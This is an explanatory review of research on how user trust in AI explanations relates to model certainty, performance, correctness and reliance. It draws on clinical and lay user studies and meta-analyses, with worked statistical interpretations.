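# User trust in AI explanations: how it relates to model certainty, performance, correctness and intention to use

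## What do these studies measure?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. The explanation may be a highlighted patch of an image, a list of the most important factors, a similar past case or a few sentences of written reasoning. Much of the field assumes that people will trust a system more once they can see its reasons, but Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, call the evidence mixed. Researchers test this assumption in user studies, where people work with a system, see its explanations and rate how much they trust it. Many of these studies also report that trust correlates with the certainty the system displays, its accuracy, whether a given answer was right, or people's willingness to use it.

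*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a fairly typical experiment, in which 28 clinicians in the United States, most of them radiologists, diagnosed ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They diagnosed ten images alone, then ten with a model's diagnosis beside each image. In the third round, the screen also showed a percentage for each of the three diagnoses. The fourth round added a highlight over the suspected tumour, and the last marked areas of high and low confidence within the image. After each image that came with a model's diagnosis, the clinicians gave ratings in answer to "How much do you trust the AI system?" and "How much do you agree with AI suggestion?" Those who disagreed then entered their own diagnosis.

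### Trust in what?

Suppose a model labels an image "malignant, 93%" and outlines a dark patch. Trust in the explanation is the clinician's belief that the outline marks a real tumour and that the diagnosis is based on it. Trust in the output is the belief that the diagnosis is right for this patient, and trust in the system is the expectation that the model will be dependable for the next patient as well. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model when entering the final diagnosis. A clinician can find the outline badly placed and still accept the diagnosis, or think well of the system and overrule it on this image.

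Questionnaires often leave unclear whether they measure trust in the system or in a single output. The trust question in the ultrasound experiment names the system, but the clinicians answered it for every image, and Rezaeian and colleagues describe the answers as trust in the AI's suggestions. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had 116 clinicians rate their trust from 1 to 10 on each of about 15 images of moles and melanomas. Trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Because the ratings differed this much with agreement on individual images, they must at least partly measure trust in the output.

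*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes trust questions that range from "Do you trust the AI assistance?" to whether people trusted it "to correctly grade the injuries". Another item requires respondents to judge cause and effect themselves, by reporting whether the explanation adds to their trust in the predictions. The timing of a question also affects what it measures. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of skin cancer detection, participants rated the system after reading a description of it, during the task and at the end, so the first rating can only reflect the description.

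Researchers give much less attention to trust in the explanation itself, and liking an explanation is not a measure of that trust. The participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) valued the explanations and looked at them for longer, and several said that explanations raised their trust, but their scores on a trust questionnaire did not rise significantly.

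### Saying and doing

Most definitions treat trust as an attitude. The most widely used, from John Lee and Katrina See, describes it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where the person has something to lose. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that a questionnaire can measure this attitude but a count of accepted advice cannot. They compare two experiments. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, defined trust as the share of cases in which people accepted the machine's answer, and found that explanations raised it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, measured trust with a rating scale, and found that explanations had no effect on it. Because both studies called their outcome trust, the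 results could easily seem contradictory.

Despite the criticism, recent studies still use other measures to stand in for trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) calls reliance "demonstrated trust", and *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses users' accuracy estimates as an indirect measure of trust. People can also be more likely to follow advice that they say they trust less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some versions of an AI's advice than in the Centor score, a familiar clinical checklist, but were more likely to agree with the AI.

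Agreement is an imprecise measure of reliance, because a radiologist who would have said "malignant" anyway agrees with the model without relying on it. A more precise method is to record each person's answer before and after they see the advice. For numerical tasks, researchers then compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first values a house at 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. For yes-or-no tasks, the equivalent is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer.

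Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so users can rely on AI too much or too little. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on written AI reasoning, participants flagged errors in the reasoning, said whether they agreed with the verdict and rated their trust. Because these measures are separate, missing an error and then relying heavily on the AI counts as a failure, whereas a single trust score would have counted it as a success.

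### Trust and distrust

Many questionnaires treat distrust as the low end of the trust scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for the most widely used one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote in 2000 for automated systems. It has seven statements that express trust and five that express distrust. Each of the 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other. A statistical model with two separate attitudes fitted the answers better than a model with one, although one of the usual indices of fit still fell short of its threshold. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would make them exact opposites. Positive feelings while watching correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, whereas the two correlations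 would be about the same size if distrust were just the opposite of trust.

Trust and distrust may not be separate attitudes. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) discusses an objection from Schoorman and colleagues, who hold that researchers of distrust have merely reversed the scoring of trust questions. People may answer negatively worded statements differently, which alone could make distrust look like a second attitude in the data. The pattern of feelings does not rule this out, since answers to positive words might correlate whatever the topic. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) gives some support to the two-attitude view. In its newer questionnaire, people's trust in outsiders was associated with their trust in AI but not with the risk they saw in it.

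The question matters in practice because trust and distrust might coexist. Visser and colleagues describe a combination of high trust and high distrust in which a person takes the available opportunities while watching for errors. A hospital would want something close to this from a radiologist, but a single trust score would place such a person somewhere in the middle.

### What researchers compare trust with

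**Certainty.** For each ultrasound image, the model assigned a probability to each of three diagnoses, and the highest probability is its certainty. The model had a certainty even in the round where clinicians saw only a diagnosis. Certainty shown on the screen is called displayed confidence. It can also be expressed in words, as when Chanda and colleagues labelled features of a mole as having "strong evidence" or "some evidence". Certainty is well calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so about nine in ten of all cases marked 90% are correct. Many of the same studies also record clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which is a separate measure.

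**Performance.** Stated performance is what users are told about how well the system works. Chanda and colleagues told their participants the AI's sensitivity (the share of melanomas it catches) and specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly clears). Observed performance is the accuracy users see while using the system, which can differ widely from its average. The ultrasound model was right 81% of the time overall. Over many sets of ten randomly drawn cases, a model with that accuracy would make no mistakes in about one set in eight, and four or more in about one set in ten. Perceived performance is the accuracy users believe the system has, whatever they heard or saw.

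**Correctness** is whether a single output is right, as established by an outside standard such as a biopsy. Participants usually don't know whether a diagnosis is right when they rate their trust in it, so their ratings can track correctness only through their own expertise, the displayed confidence or the explanation. Correctness is distinct from explanation fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. For example, skin-cancer models are sometimes influenced by a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in the photograph. A faithful explanation would then highlight the ruler or mark, and the diagnosis might still be correct. In the ultrasound system, one network outlined the tumour and a second made the diagnosis from the outlined image. The outline therefore showed clinicians where the system had found something suspicious, but not which features led the second network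 to classify it as malignant.

**Intention to use** is whether people say they would use the system. It differs from reliance, which is what they do with a given piece of advice. It can overlap with trust, because some trust questionnaires include items about willingness to follow a system's advice.

Researchers can work out a model's certainty, its actual accuracy and whether it is correct in a given case without asking participants, but they can learn about reported trust, perceived performance and intention to use only from users' answers.

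### Reading the numbers

Many of these results are correlations, written r. An r of 1 means that two measures fit a rising straight line exactly, −1 that they fit a falling one exactly, and 0 that they have no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common. Trust and distrust, with an r of −0.70, share about half of their variance (49%), while two measures with an r of 0.30 share only 9%.

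A statistically significant correlation can still be small. Significance means that chance alone would seldom produce a figure that far from zero. Chanda and colleagues correlated clinicians' trust with the overlap between the features the clinicians picked out on a lesion and those given in the AI's explanation. When the clinician and the AI had made the same diagnosis, the correlation was 0.087, which was statistically significant but amounts to less than 1% of shared variance (strictly, variance in rank order, since the study correlated ranks).

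A 95% confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. The interval's width depends heavily on the number of participants. An r of 0.30 from 24 people has an interval from about −0.12 to 0.63, which includes both a weak negative relation and a strong positive one. The same r from 165 people has an interval from about 0.15 to 0.43.

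Studies that look at several factors at once report coefficients. A standardised coefficient of 0.30 between perceived accuracy and trust means that people one standard deviation higher in perceived accuracy score 0.30 standard deviations higher in trust, with the other factors in the model held equal. This coefficient equals the correlation r when the model has only one factor. With several factors it usually differs from r, and its square is no longer a share of variance. Papers often use the symbol β for both standardised coefficients and coefficients in raw units. Rezaeian and colleagues, for example, report a raw β of −0.163 for trust on images with low displayed confidence, which means trust was 0.163 points lower on the rating scale than for images that showed no confidence figure.

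Studies report odds ratios when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a user accepts advice. If half of the users accept advice without an explanation, the odds are 1 to 1. If two thirds accept it with an explanation, the odds are 2 to 1, and the odds ratio is 2. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Acceptance rose by a third here, so readers who take an odds ratio of 2 to mean "twice as many" will overestimate the effect.

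In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions of a system. In a within-subjects design, the same people see every version, which cancels out stable differences in how trusting they are, but the order of the versions can affect the results. In both clinical experiments, everyone used the AI without explanations first, so growing familiarity could account for some of any change in trust. Correlations can be measured across people, to test whether those who trust more also score higher on something else, or across cases, to test whether trust is higher on some images than on others, and either correlation can exist without the other.

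A researcher may set a factor or only record it. Rezaeian and colleagues set which explanation appeared in each round, but they only recorded the model's certainty about each image afterwards, classing a highest probability of 90% or more as high. Recording a factor gives weaker evidence of cause than setting it, because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, the images in the high-certainty group may also have been easier to read.

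### Who takes part

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviews 73 papers containing 77 user studies, nearly all of them from 2020 or later. The studies measured 30 different properties. Trust in the AI system was the most common (46 studies), ahead of understanding of the system (31), satisfaction with the explanation (22) and performance on the task (20). Some of the 46 studies measured trust by counting agreement with the AI's advice, while others used ratings.

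Trust leads this count partly because of how the studies were found. Kim and colleagues searched for abstracts containing "trust" or one of a few related words, and they acknowledge that this skewed the sample. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) searched major computing conferences without requiring the word. They list 31 of their 97 papers under trust, about a third, compared with 60% of the studies in Kim and colleagues' review.

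| Participants in the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed | Studies | Average number of people | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who would use the system | 26 (34%) | 24 | 2–124 |
| Lay people who would use the system | 18 (23%) | 141 | 11–500 |
| Lay people who are not the intended users | 33 (43%) | 165 | 5–1,343 |

The largest group consists mostly of people recruited through online platforms, who might be judging a medical or financial tool they will never need. This larger sample gives more precise estimates, but they measure trust only in a weak sense. Lee and See's definition requires a person to have something to lose, and a paid participant who accepts a wrong diagnosis on a screen loses very little. The experts know the consequences of a mistake, but there are usually too few of them to estimate a modest correlation precisely.

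The review also excludes image-based systems, chatbots and robots, so it covers neither of the two clinical experiments above. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, partly fills that gap with 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence. They included trust questionnaires, surveys about accepting new technology, and questions about how plausible the explanation looked. Kim and colleagues found similar variety among their 73 papers, only 19 of which used an established questionnaire or framework that at least one other paper had also used.

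## Do people trust an AI more when it explains itself?

On average, people report slightly more trust in an AI system that explains itself, but many studies find no difference and a few find less trust. Nearly all these studies measure trust in the system or its output, not in the explanation.

The broadest estimate comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 90 studies into one average. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218, which means the two share slightly less than 4% of their variance.

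In an experiment where half of the participants see explanations and half do not, an r of 0.196 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups' average trust. A randomly chosen person who saw explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

Trust correlates more strongly with some other factors than with explainability. *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 65 articles on chatbots, voice assistants and similar products. Trust correlated at 0.430 with the product's performance, 0.409 with intention to use it and 0.281 with a human-like manner. All three correlations are stronger than Atf and Lewis's average for explainability, but the comparison is rough. It uses two different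 sets of studies, because Zhang and colleagues did not include explanations among their factors. Also, people who rate a product's performance and their trust in it on the same questionnaire tend to give both similar marks.

### How far the studies differ

Two studies of the same question will get different results by chance because they have different participants. Meta-analyses report I², the share of the variation between results that such chance differences don't explain. In Atf and Lewis's data it is 78%, so most of the variation comes from explainability and trust being more closely related in some settings than in others. Tau², the variance of the true correlations around their average, measures how large these differences are, which I² does not. Here it is 0.009.

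The true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.095, the square root of their variance, 0.009. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or between about 0.01 and 0.38. Meta-analysts normally calculate this range on a transformed scale, Fisher's z, which lowers the upper end to 0.37.

This range, called a prediction interval, shows where the true correlation is likely to fall in a new setting, such as a particular hospital with a particular kind of explanation. It is much wider than the confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218 because that interval covers only the average over all settings, which 90 studies can estimate quite precisely. In a new setting, the true correlation could be almost zero or nearly twice the average, though it would seldom be negative. A developer who adds explanations to a product therefore can't count on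 even a small gain in trust.

Observed results will vary more than this, because small samples add chance error. If the true correlations vary as Atf and Lewis estimate, a simple study with 24 people (the average for expert users in Kim and colleagues' review) would have about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant rise in trust, and about a one in five chance of finding a negative correlation. With 165 people (the average for lay people who were not the intended users), the chance of a significant rise would still be only about 64%. We should therefore expect mixed results from a small positive relation, even if every study is done well.

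### Flaws in the meta-analysis

The 0.196 comes from the paper's tables, but in the text Atf and Lewis give 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210. Z, which is the average divided by its standard error, is 17.126 in the tables and 7.68 in the text. The figures in the tables are consistent with each other, but those in the text are not. An interval from 0.174 to 0.210 implies a Z of about 20, while a Z of 7.68 implies an interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.24. All of these Z values are far above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and the two averages are almost the same. The errors therefore make little difference to the conclusion, but they are a reason for caution about figures that readers cannot recalculate.

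The choice of studies is a more serious problem. Atf and Lewis set out to exclude qualitative research, but they describe 30 of their 90 studies as using qualitative measures of trust. Someone has to convert interviews into numbers to calculate a correlation, so a third of the data may rest on doubtful conversions. Their search also admitted review articles, so they could have counted the same experiment twice. They mention a forest plot, which charts each study's result, but the only figure they print is a funnel plot, which plots results against precision to check whether small studies with disappointing results are missing.

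Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" or "low" in others. By the usual convention, in which 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, it is closer to small. They also conclude that explainability contributes to trust, but surveys of how explainable a system seems cannot establish cause. One such survey, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, covered 342 AI users in South Korea. People who found AI more explainable also felt they understood it better, and those who felt they understood it reported more trust. Trust was more strongly associated with perceived accuracy than with perceived understanding. All the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, and the survey's conclusion includes a warning against inferring cause from them.

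The average of about 0.2 can therefore serve as a rough benchmark, but its third decimal place is not meaningful, and the narrow confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

### Counting the studies

Rong and colleagues counted how many studies found more trust, rather than calculating an average. They looked at studies that compared explanations with no explanations or with randomly generated ones, and concluded that about half found a benefit. Their text lists eight papers with a positive result and six without, while their table lists nine findings on each side. One paper appears on both sides of the table because, in that study, confidence scores raised trust but Shapley values (which divide the credit for an output among the inputs) did not.

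In an experiment on medical advice, participants relied on the advice more when they saw explanations, but their reported trust did not rise significantly. This result is also listed inconsistently, as a success in the text but as mixed in the table. Another mixed result comes from automated driving, where explanations raised trust in a simulation but not when people watched footage of real roads.

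Results for clinicians are just as mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that tested explanations on practising clinicians and measured trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten.

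Some of the five positive results are weak evidence. In a study of pathologists, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. A survey in Taiwan asked 295 physicians whether explanations increased their trust. Both studies relied on participants to judge what had affected their own trust. A third study, on antibiotic resistance, did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. By contrast, one of the studies that found no effect was a larger experiment in which 223 doctors saw X-rays with and without annotations. The annotations made little or no difference to trust, although they helped non-radiologists diagnose more accurately.

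A newer count looks much more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* classed 24 of its 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence as positive.

| Review | Findings on trust | Higher | Mixed | No effect | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues, various users | 18 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues, clinicians | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
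| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, clinicians | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The high share in the last row is probably partly due to weak study designs. Of the 51 studies in that review, 20 only asked clinicians to rate explanations and had no comparison condition. A high trust rating in such a study could mean that the explanation helped or that the clinicians would have trusted the system anyway. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

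Those eight give less reason for confidence in explanations. In the ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, more detailed explanations had no significant effect on trust. In a survey, 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high trust ratings, but the survey had no comparison. In a third study, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation, assigned at random. They reported the most trust with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the AI to reach a different answer. This is good evidence that the kind of explanation matters, but no group went without an explanation, so the study cannot show that any of the three raised trust. Rong and colleagues warn about this design because one explanation will always rank highest, even if none of them is useful.

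Results are also mixed in experiments outside medicine. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and found that explanations often raise trust, sometimes have no effect and occasionally lower it, especially when the AI is not very accurate. Individual results range from a 17.5% rise in trust in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study to an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people trusted the system most without explanations. Many of the reviewed experiments used mock-ups instead of working AI, which lets researchers control how accurate the system appears but means that participants may never see the faults of a real one.

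Even a clear rise in trust can be hard to attribute to explanations. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying a few at a time. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after a baseline phase and again after a phase with explanations. The average score rose from 56.4 to 59.9 for those who saw explanations as rules. This is a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations, the size expected from the meta-analysis. Scores also rose significantly with visual and verbal explanations. But part of the gain may have come from practice, because the questionnaire includes items on familiarity and on a person's general tendency to trust, and these scores rose as well.

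### Different people, different reactions

An average change close to zero can hide large changes in both directions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians in the United Kingdom estimated the age of foetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Clinicians normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study they judged by eye. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, held at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw an AI model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation matched parts of the new image to parts of images from the model's training data.

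The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. With explanations, it fell further to 14.3 days, but this change was not statistically significant. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant. The weight of advice, a measure of reliance, was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, which was also not a significant difference.

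Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The meta-analysis implies a gap of about 0.4 points on this scale, and a study would need roughly 50 clinicians to have a good chance of detecting it. The fixed order of the stages is another limitation.

Individual clinicians responded differently to the explanations. When the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. They commented that seeing which parts of the image the model used "improved my level of trust and understanding". Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. They wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

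Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve their estimates. The correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74, although with ten people the 95% interval was about −0.93 to −0.21. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not suit the way some clinicians reason. Sonographers are used to measurements and anatomical landmarks, whereas these explanations relied on visual resemblance. One clinician complained that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image".

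People may also ignore explanations. In one study reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed redundant, too complex or likely to slow them down. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. Adding more explanations can make this worse. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explainability, reports that several explanations at once increased users' mental effort.

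The small extra improvement in the foetal-age estimates fits a wider pattern. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants and found that explanations add little to people's performance beyond the AI's advice alone. The gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. This meta-analysis covers performance, not trust, but weak study designs could inflate results for trust in the same way.

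### Explanations that give reasons for caution

Whether trust should rise also depends on what people learn from the explanation. A highlighted tumour may reassure a doctor, but an explanation of how a system goes wrong should lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind on 500 US adults. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

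All participants read the same five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group saw only the standard warning that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of language models, with examples. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health. For two of these groups, the cards also explained why the risks arise, for instance because a language model produces text according to probabilities and users often cannot trace its statements to a source. Participants then rated their trust in AI assistants for health information on 11 statements.

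Overall, the cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that explaining the causes would lower it further. Trust was about 0.2 standard deviations lower with those explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.071, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time). A rank-based test gave p = 0.046. The result is borderline, and a larger experiment might confirm a small negative effect.

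These explanations were about language models in general and did not tell participants why the chatbot gave a particular answer. Highlighted features or written reasons for a single answer could affect trust differently. But if the negative effect is real, it is the result the researchers wanted. Without the cards, the participants who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards reduced trust more in this group than among people who knew more.

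## Does trust rise with the certainty a model shows?

People tend to trust an output more when the model shows high certainty about it, but the effect is usually small and some studies find none. Displayed certainty seems to affect trust in the system as a whole even less. Most of the studies below measure trust in the output or reliance on it, and none measures trust in the explanation itself.

### What a certainty figure should do

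A certainty figure can help users decide when to trust a model only if it is well calibrated and users notice and understand it. They also have to give it some weight against everything else they know, including their own opinion of the case. A badly calibrated figure can lead people to accept the model's mistakes. The figure makes no difference if people ignore it or already feel sure of their own answer.

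A certainty figure that guides trust perfectly can improve decisions, though it may not always do so. Suppose a well-calibrated model handles 100 cases, showing 90% certainty on half of them and 60% on the other half. It will get about 45 of the first half right and 30 of the second, or 75 in total. A user working alone gets 35 right in each half, or 70 in total. If the user accepts the model's answers at 90% and relies on their own judgement at 60%, they will get about 80 right, more than either would alone.

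Now suppose the user struggles with the same cases as the model, and alone gets 40 right in the first half and 25 in the second. The same strategy produces only 70 correct answers, fewer than accepting every model answer would. The user trusted the model more where it was more reliable, but where it was less reliable, the user's own answers were still less accurate than the model's.

### The first experiments

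*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early test of this reasoning, in which the second situation arose. The 72 participants guessed whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 individuals, they read eight facts, such as age and occupation, made a guess, and then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of the participants also saw the model's certainty, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The model was well calibrated, and the researchers picked cases so that all levels of certainty from 50% to 100% were equally common.

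The researchers measured trust by how often participants switched to the model's answer, which is a measure of reliance. Participants who weren't shown the model's certainty switched at about the same rate however certain it was. When certainty was shown, participants switched much more often if it was above 80%, and at roughly the same rate as without it if it was lower. The same happened among participants who had to choose whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer.

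But participants' final answers were no more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, which did better at every level of certainty. People could tell from a low certainty figure that the model might be wrong, but their own answers were even less reliable in those cases.

In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how each fact had pushed the prediction up or down, with no certainty figure. They switched at about the same rate however certain the model was, as they did with no extra information. In theory, the chart could also have revealed uncertainty, because no fact would stand out when the model was unsure. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect, although the certainty figure made a detectable difference in a group of the same size.

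Certainty looked less important in a later experiment, reported in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022). Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and a certainty score between 0 and 1. The researchers randomly assigned people to models that differed in certainty, stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed.

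Rechkemmer and Yin found that before participants had observed a model's accuracy, its level of certainty explained about 11% of the variance in their belief that its predictions were correct. But it explained almost none of the variance in the trust they reported (p = 0.973), and 0.5% or less of the variance in how often they followed the model. The model's stated accuracy explained 3.5% of the variance in reported trust. Once participants had observed the model's accuracy, it had more influence than certainty on every measure except belief in the predictions.

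This result fits the distinction between trust in an output and trust in a system. Participants rated their belief in each prediction, which reflects trust in the output, while the trust question was about the model. However, they gave the belief rating on the same 0-to-1 scale as the certainty score they had just read. Some may have repeated a number close to that score, which would exaggerate the effect.

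### Two studies of clinicians

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, displayed certainty had no effect on trust. In the last phase, the AI listed the features behind each diagnosis, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. It labelled each feature "strong evidence" if its calibrated score was above 0.7 and "some evidence" if not. The researchers counted a diagnosis as high-certainty if at least one feature was labelled "strong evidence".

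| Average rating from 1 to 10 | High certainty | Low certainty | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's decision, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 | 0.42 |
| Trust in the AI's decision, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 | 0.6 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.319 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.039 |

When the AI's certainty was shown, clinicians' average trust differed by 0.01 points between the 1,218 high-certainty and 496 low-certainty assessments. Trust was 2.75 points higher when clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis than when they disagreed (7.55 against 4.8). Clinicians had their own opinion of every mole, and their trust was far more closely related to whether the AI's diagnosis matched that opinion than to how certain the AI was.

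Chanda and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that the labels affected clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap between high and low certainty was 0.13 points when clinicians could see the labels and 0.07 when they could not. Only one of these gaps is statistically significant, but they are so similar that chance could easily explain the difference between them.

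The labels may also have been too subtle. They described individual features, and no label or number gave the AI's certainty about the diagnosis. To recognise an uncertain diagnosis, a clinician had to notice that none of its features had strong evidence, while also looking at the outlined areas of the image.

In the ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, which displayed certainty as percentages, high percentages increased trust, while low ones reduced it slightly and also reduced agreement.

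High certainty figures also made clinicians rely on the system too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. This should not happen if the system is well calibrated and its high-certainty diagnoses are more reliable than the clinicians' own. The system may have shown high certainty for some wrong diagnoses, or the images in the later rounds may have been harder. With only ten images in each round, a few difficult ones could change the accuracy a lot.

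The effect on trust is also uncertain, since clinicians may have trusted the high-certainty diagnoses more because those images were easier to read. Chanda and colleagues checked for this by comparing trust in high- and low-certainty diagnoses when the labels were hidden, and found no significant difference. Easy images could still have affected trust in the ultrasound experiment.

### The user's own certainty

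People who feel sure of their own answer are less likely to give it up. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (an odds ratio of 0.58). If someone had a 50% chance of switching, a person one point more confident would have a 37% chance, and a person two points more confident would have a 25% chance.

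This stubbornness hurt participants' accuracy. They were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answers, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations did not help, as accuracy with them was 48.8%. The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

*Why not both?* (2025) separates the user's certainty from the model's more carefully. The study had 112 participants according to its methods section, but 120 according to its abstract. Participants used inflation-adjusted census data to predict whether people earned more than $100,000 a year. The researchers selected cases so that participants would feel sure about half of them and unsure about the rest. In each half, the model's certainty was above 80% for some cases and below 65% for others. After each case, participants rated how much they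 agreed with the statement "I trust the model's prediction for this person".

Trust was 5.5% higher when the model was certain and 7.2% higher when participants themselves felt certain. But reliance was 13.4% lower when participants felt certain. This makes sense if people who are confident in their answer see a matching prediction as a sign that the model is good, but don't need its help.

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to four groups, each of which saw more information than the last.

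| What participants saw | Trust when the model was certain, compared with uncertain |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | No significant difference |
| Prediction and probability | 9.6% higher |
| Prediction, probability and recall for each income group | No significant difference |
| All of these, plus an explanation | 12.3% higher |

Recall is the share of people in an income group that the model correctly identifies. It was 91% for people earning less than $100,000 and much lower for those earning more. According to *Why not both?*, seeing the lower figure reminded participants that a confident prediction could still be wrong, so they gave less weight to the probability. The explanation showed which facts had influenced the prediction, so participants could judge each case for themselves. When the reasons looked sensible, they may have trusted a confident prediction despite the low recall.

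The recall figures also affected reliance. Participants who were unsure and disagreed with a confident prediction of a lower income switched to it 89% of the time with the figures and 60% without them. For confident predictions of a higher income, they switched 41% of the time with the figures and 57% without.

But recall measures the share of a group that a model correctly identifies, not how often its predictions are right. If a model identifies ten of 20 high earners and wrongly labels two other people as high earners, its recall for high earners is 50%, but ten of its 12 predictions of a high income are right, or 83%. Participants who treated low recall as a sign of unreliable predictions may therefore have been too cautious. *Why not both?* makes the same mistake when it describes 91% as the model's success rate for predictions of a lower income.

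Each group had only about 28 people. A statistical test supports the claim that the effect of certainty differed between groups (p = 0.002), but the reasons for the differences are still a matter of interpretation.

### When does certainty affect trust?

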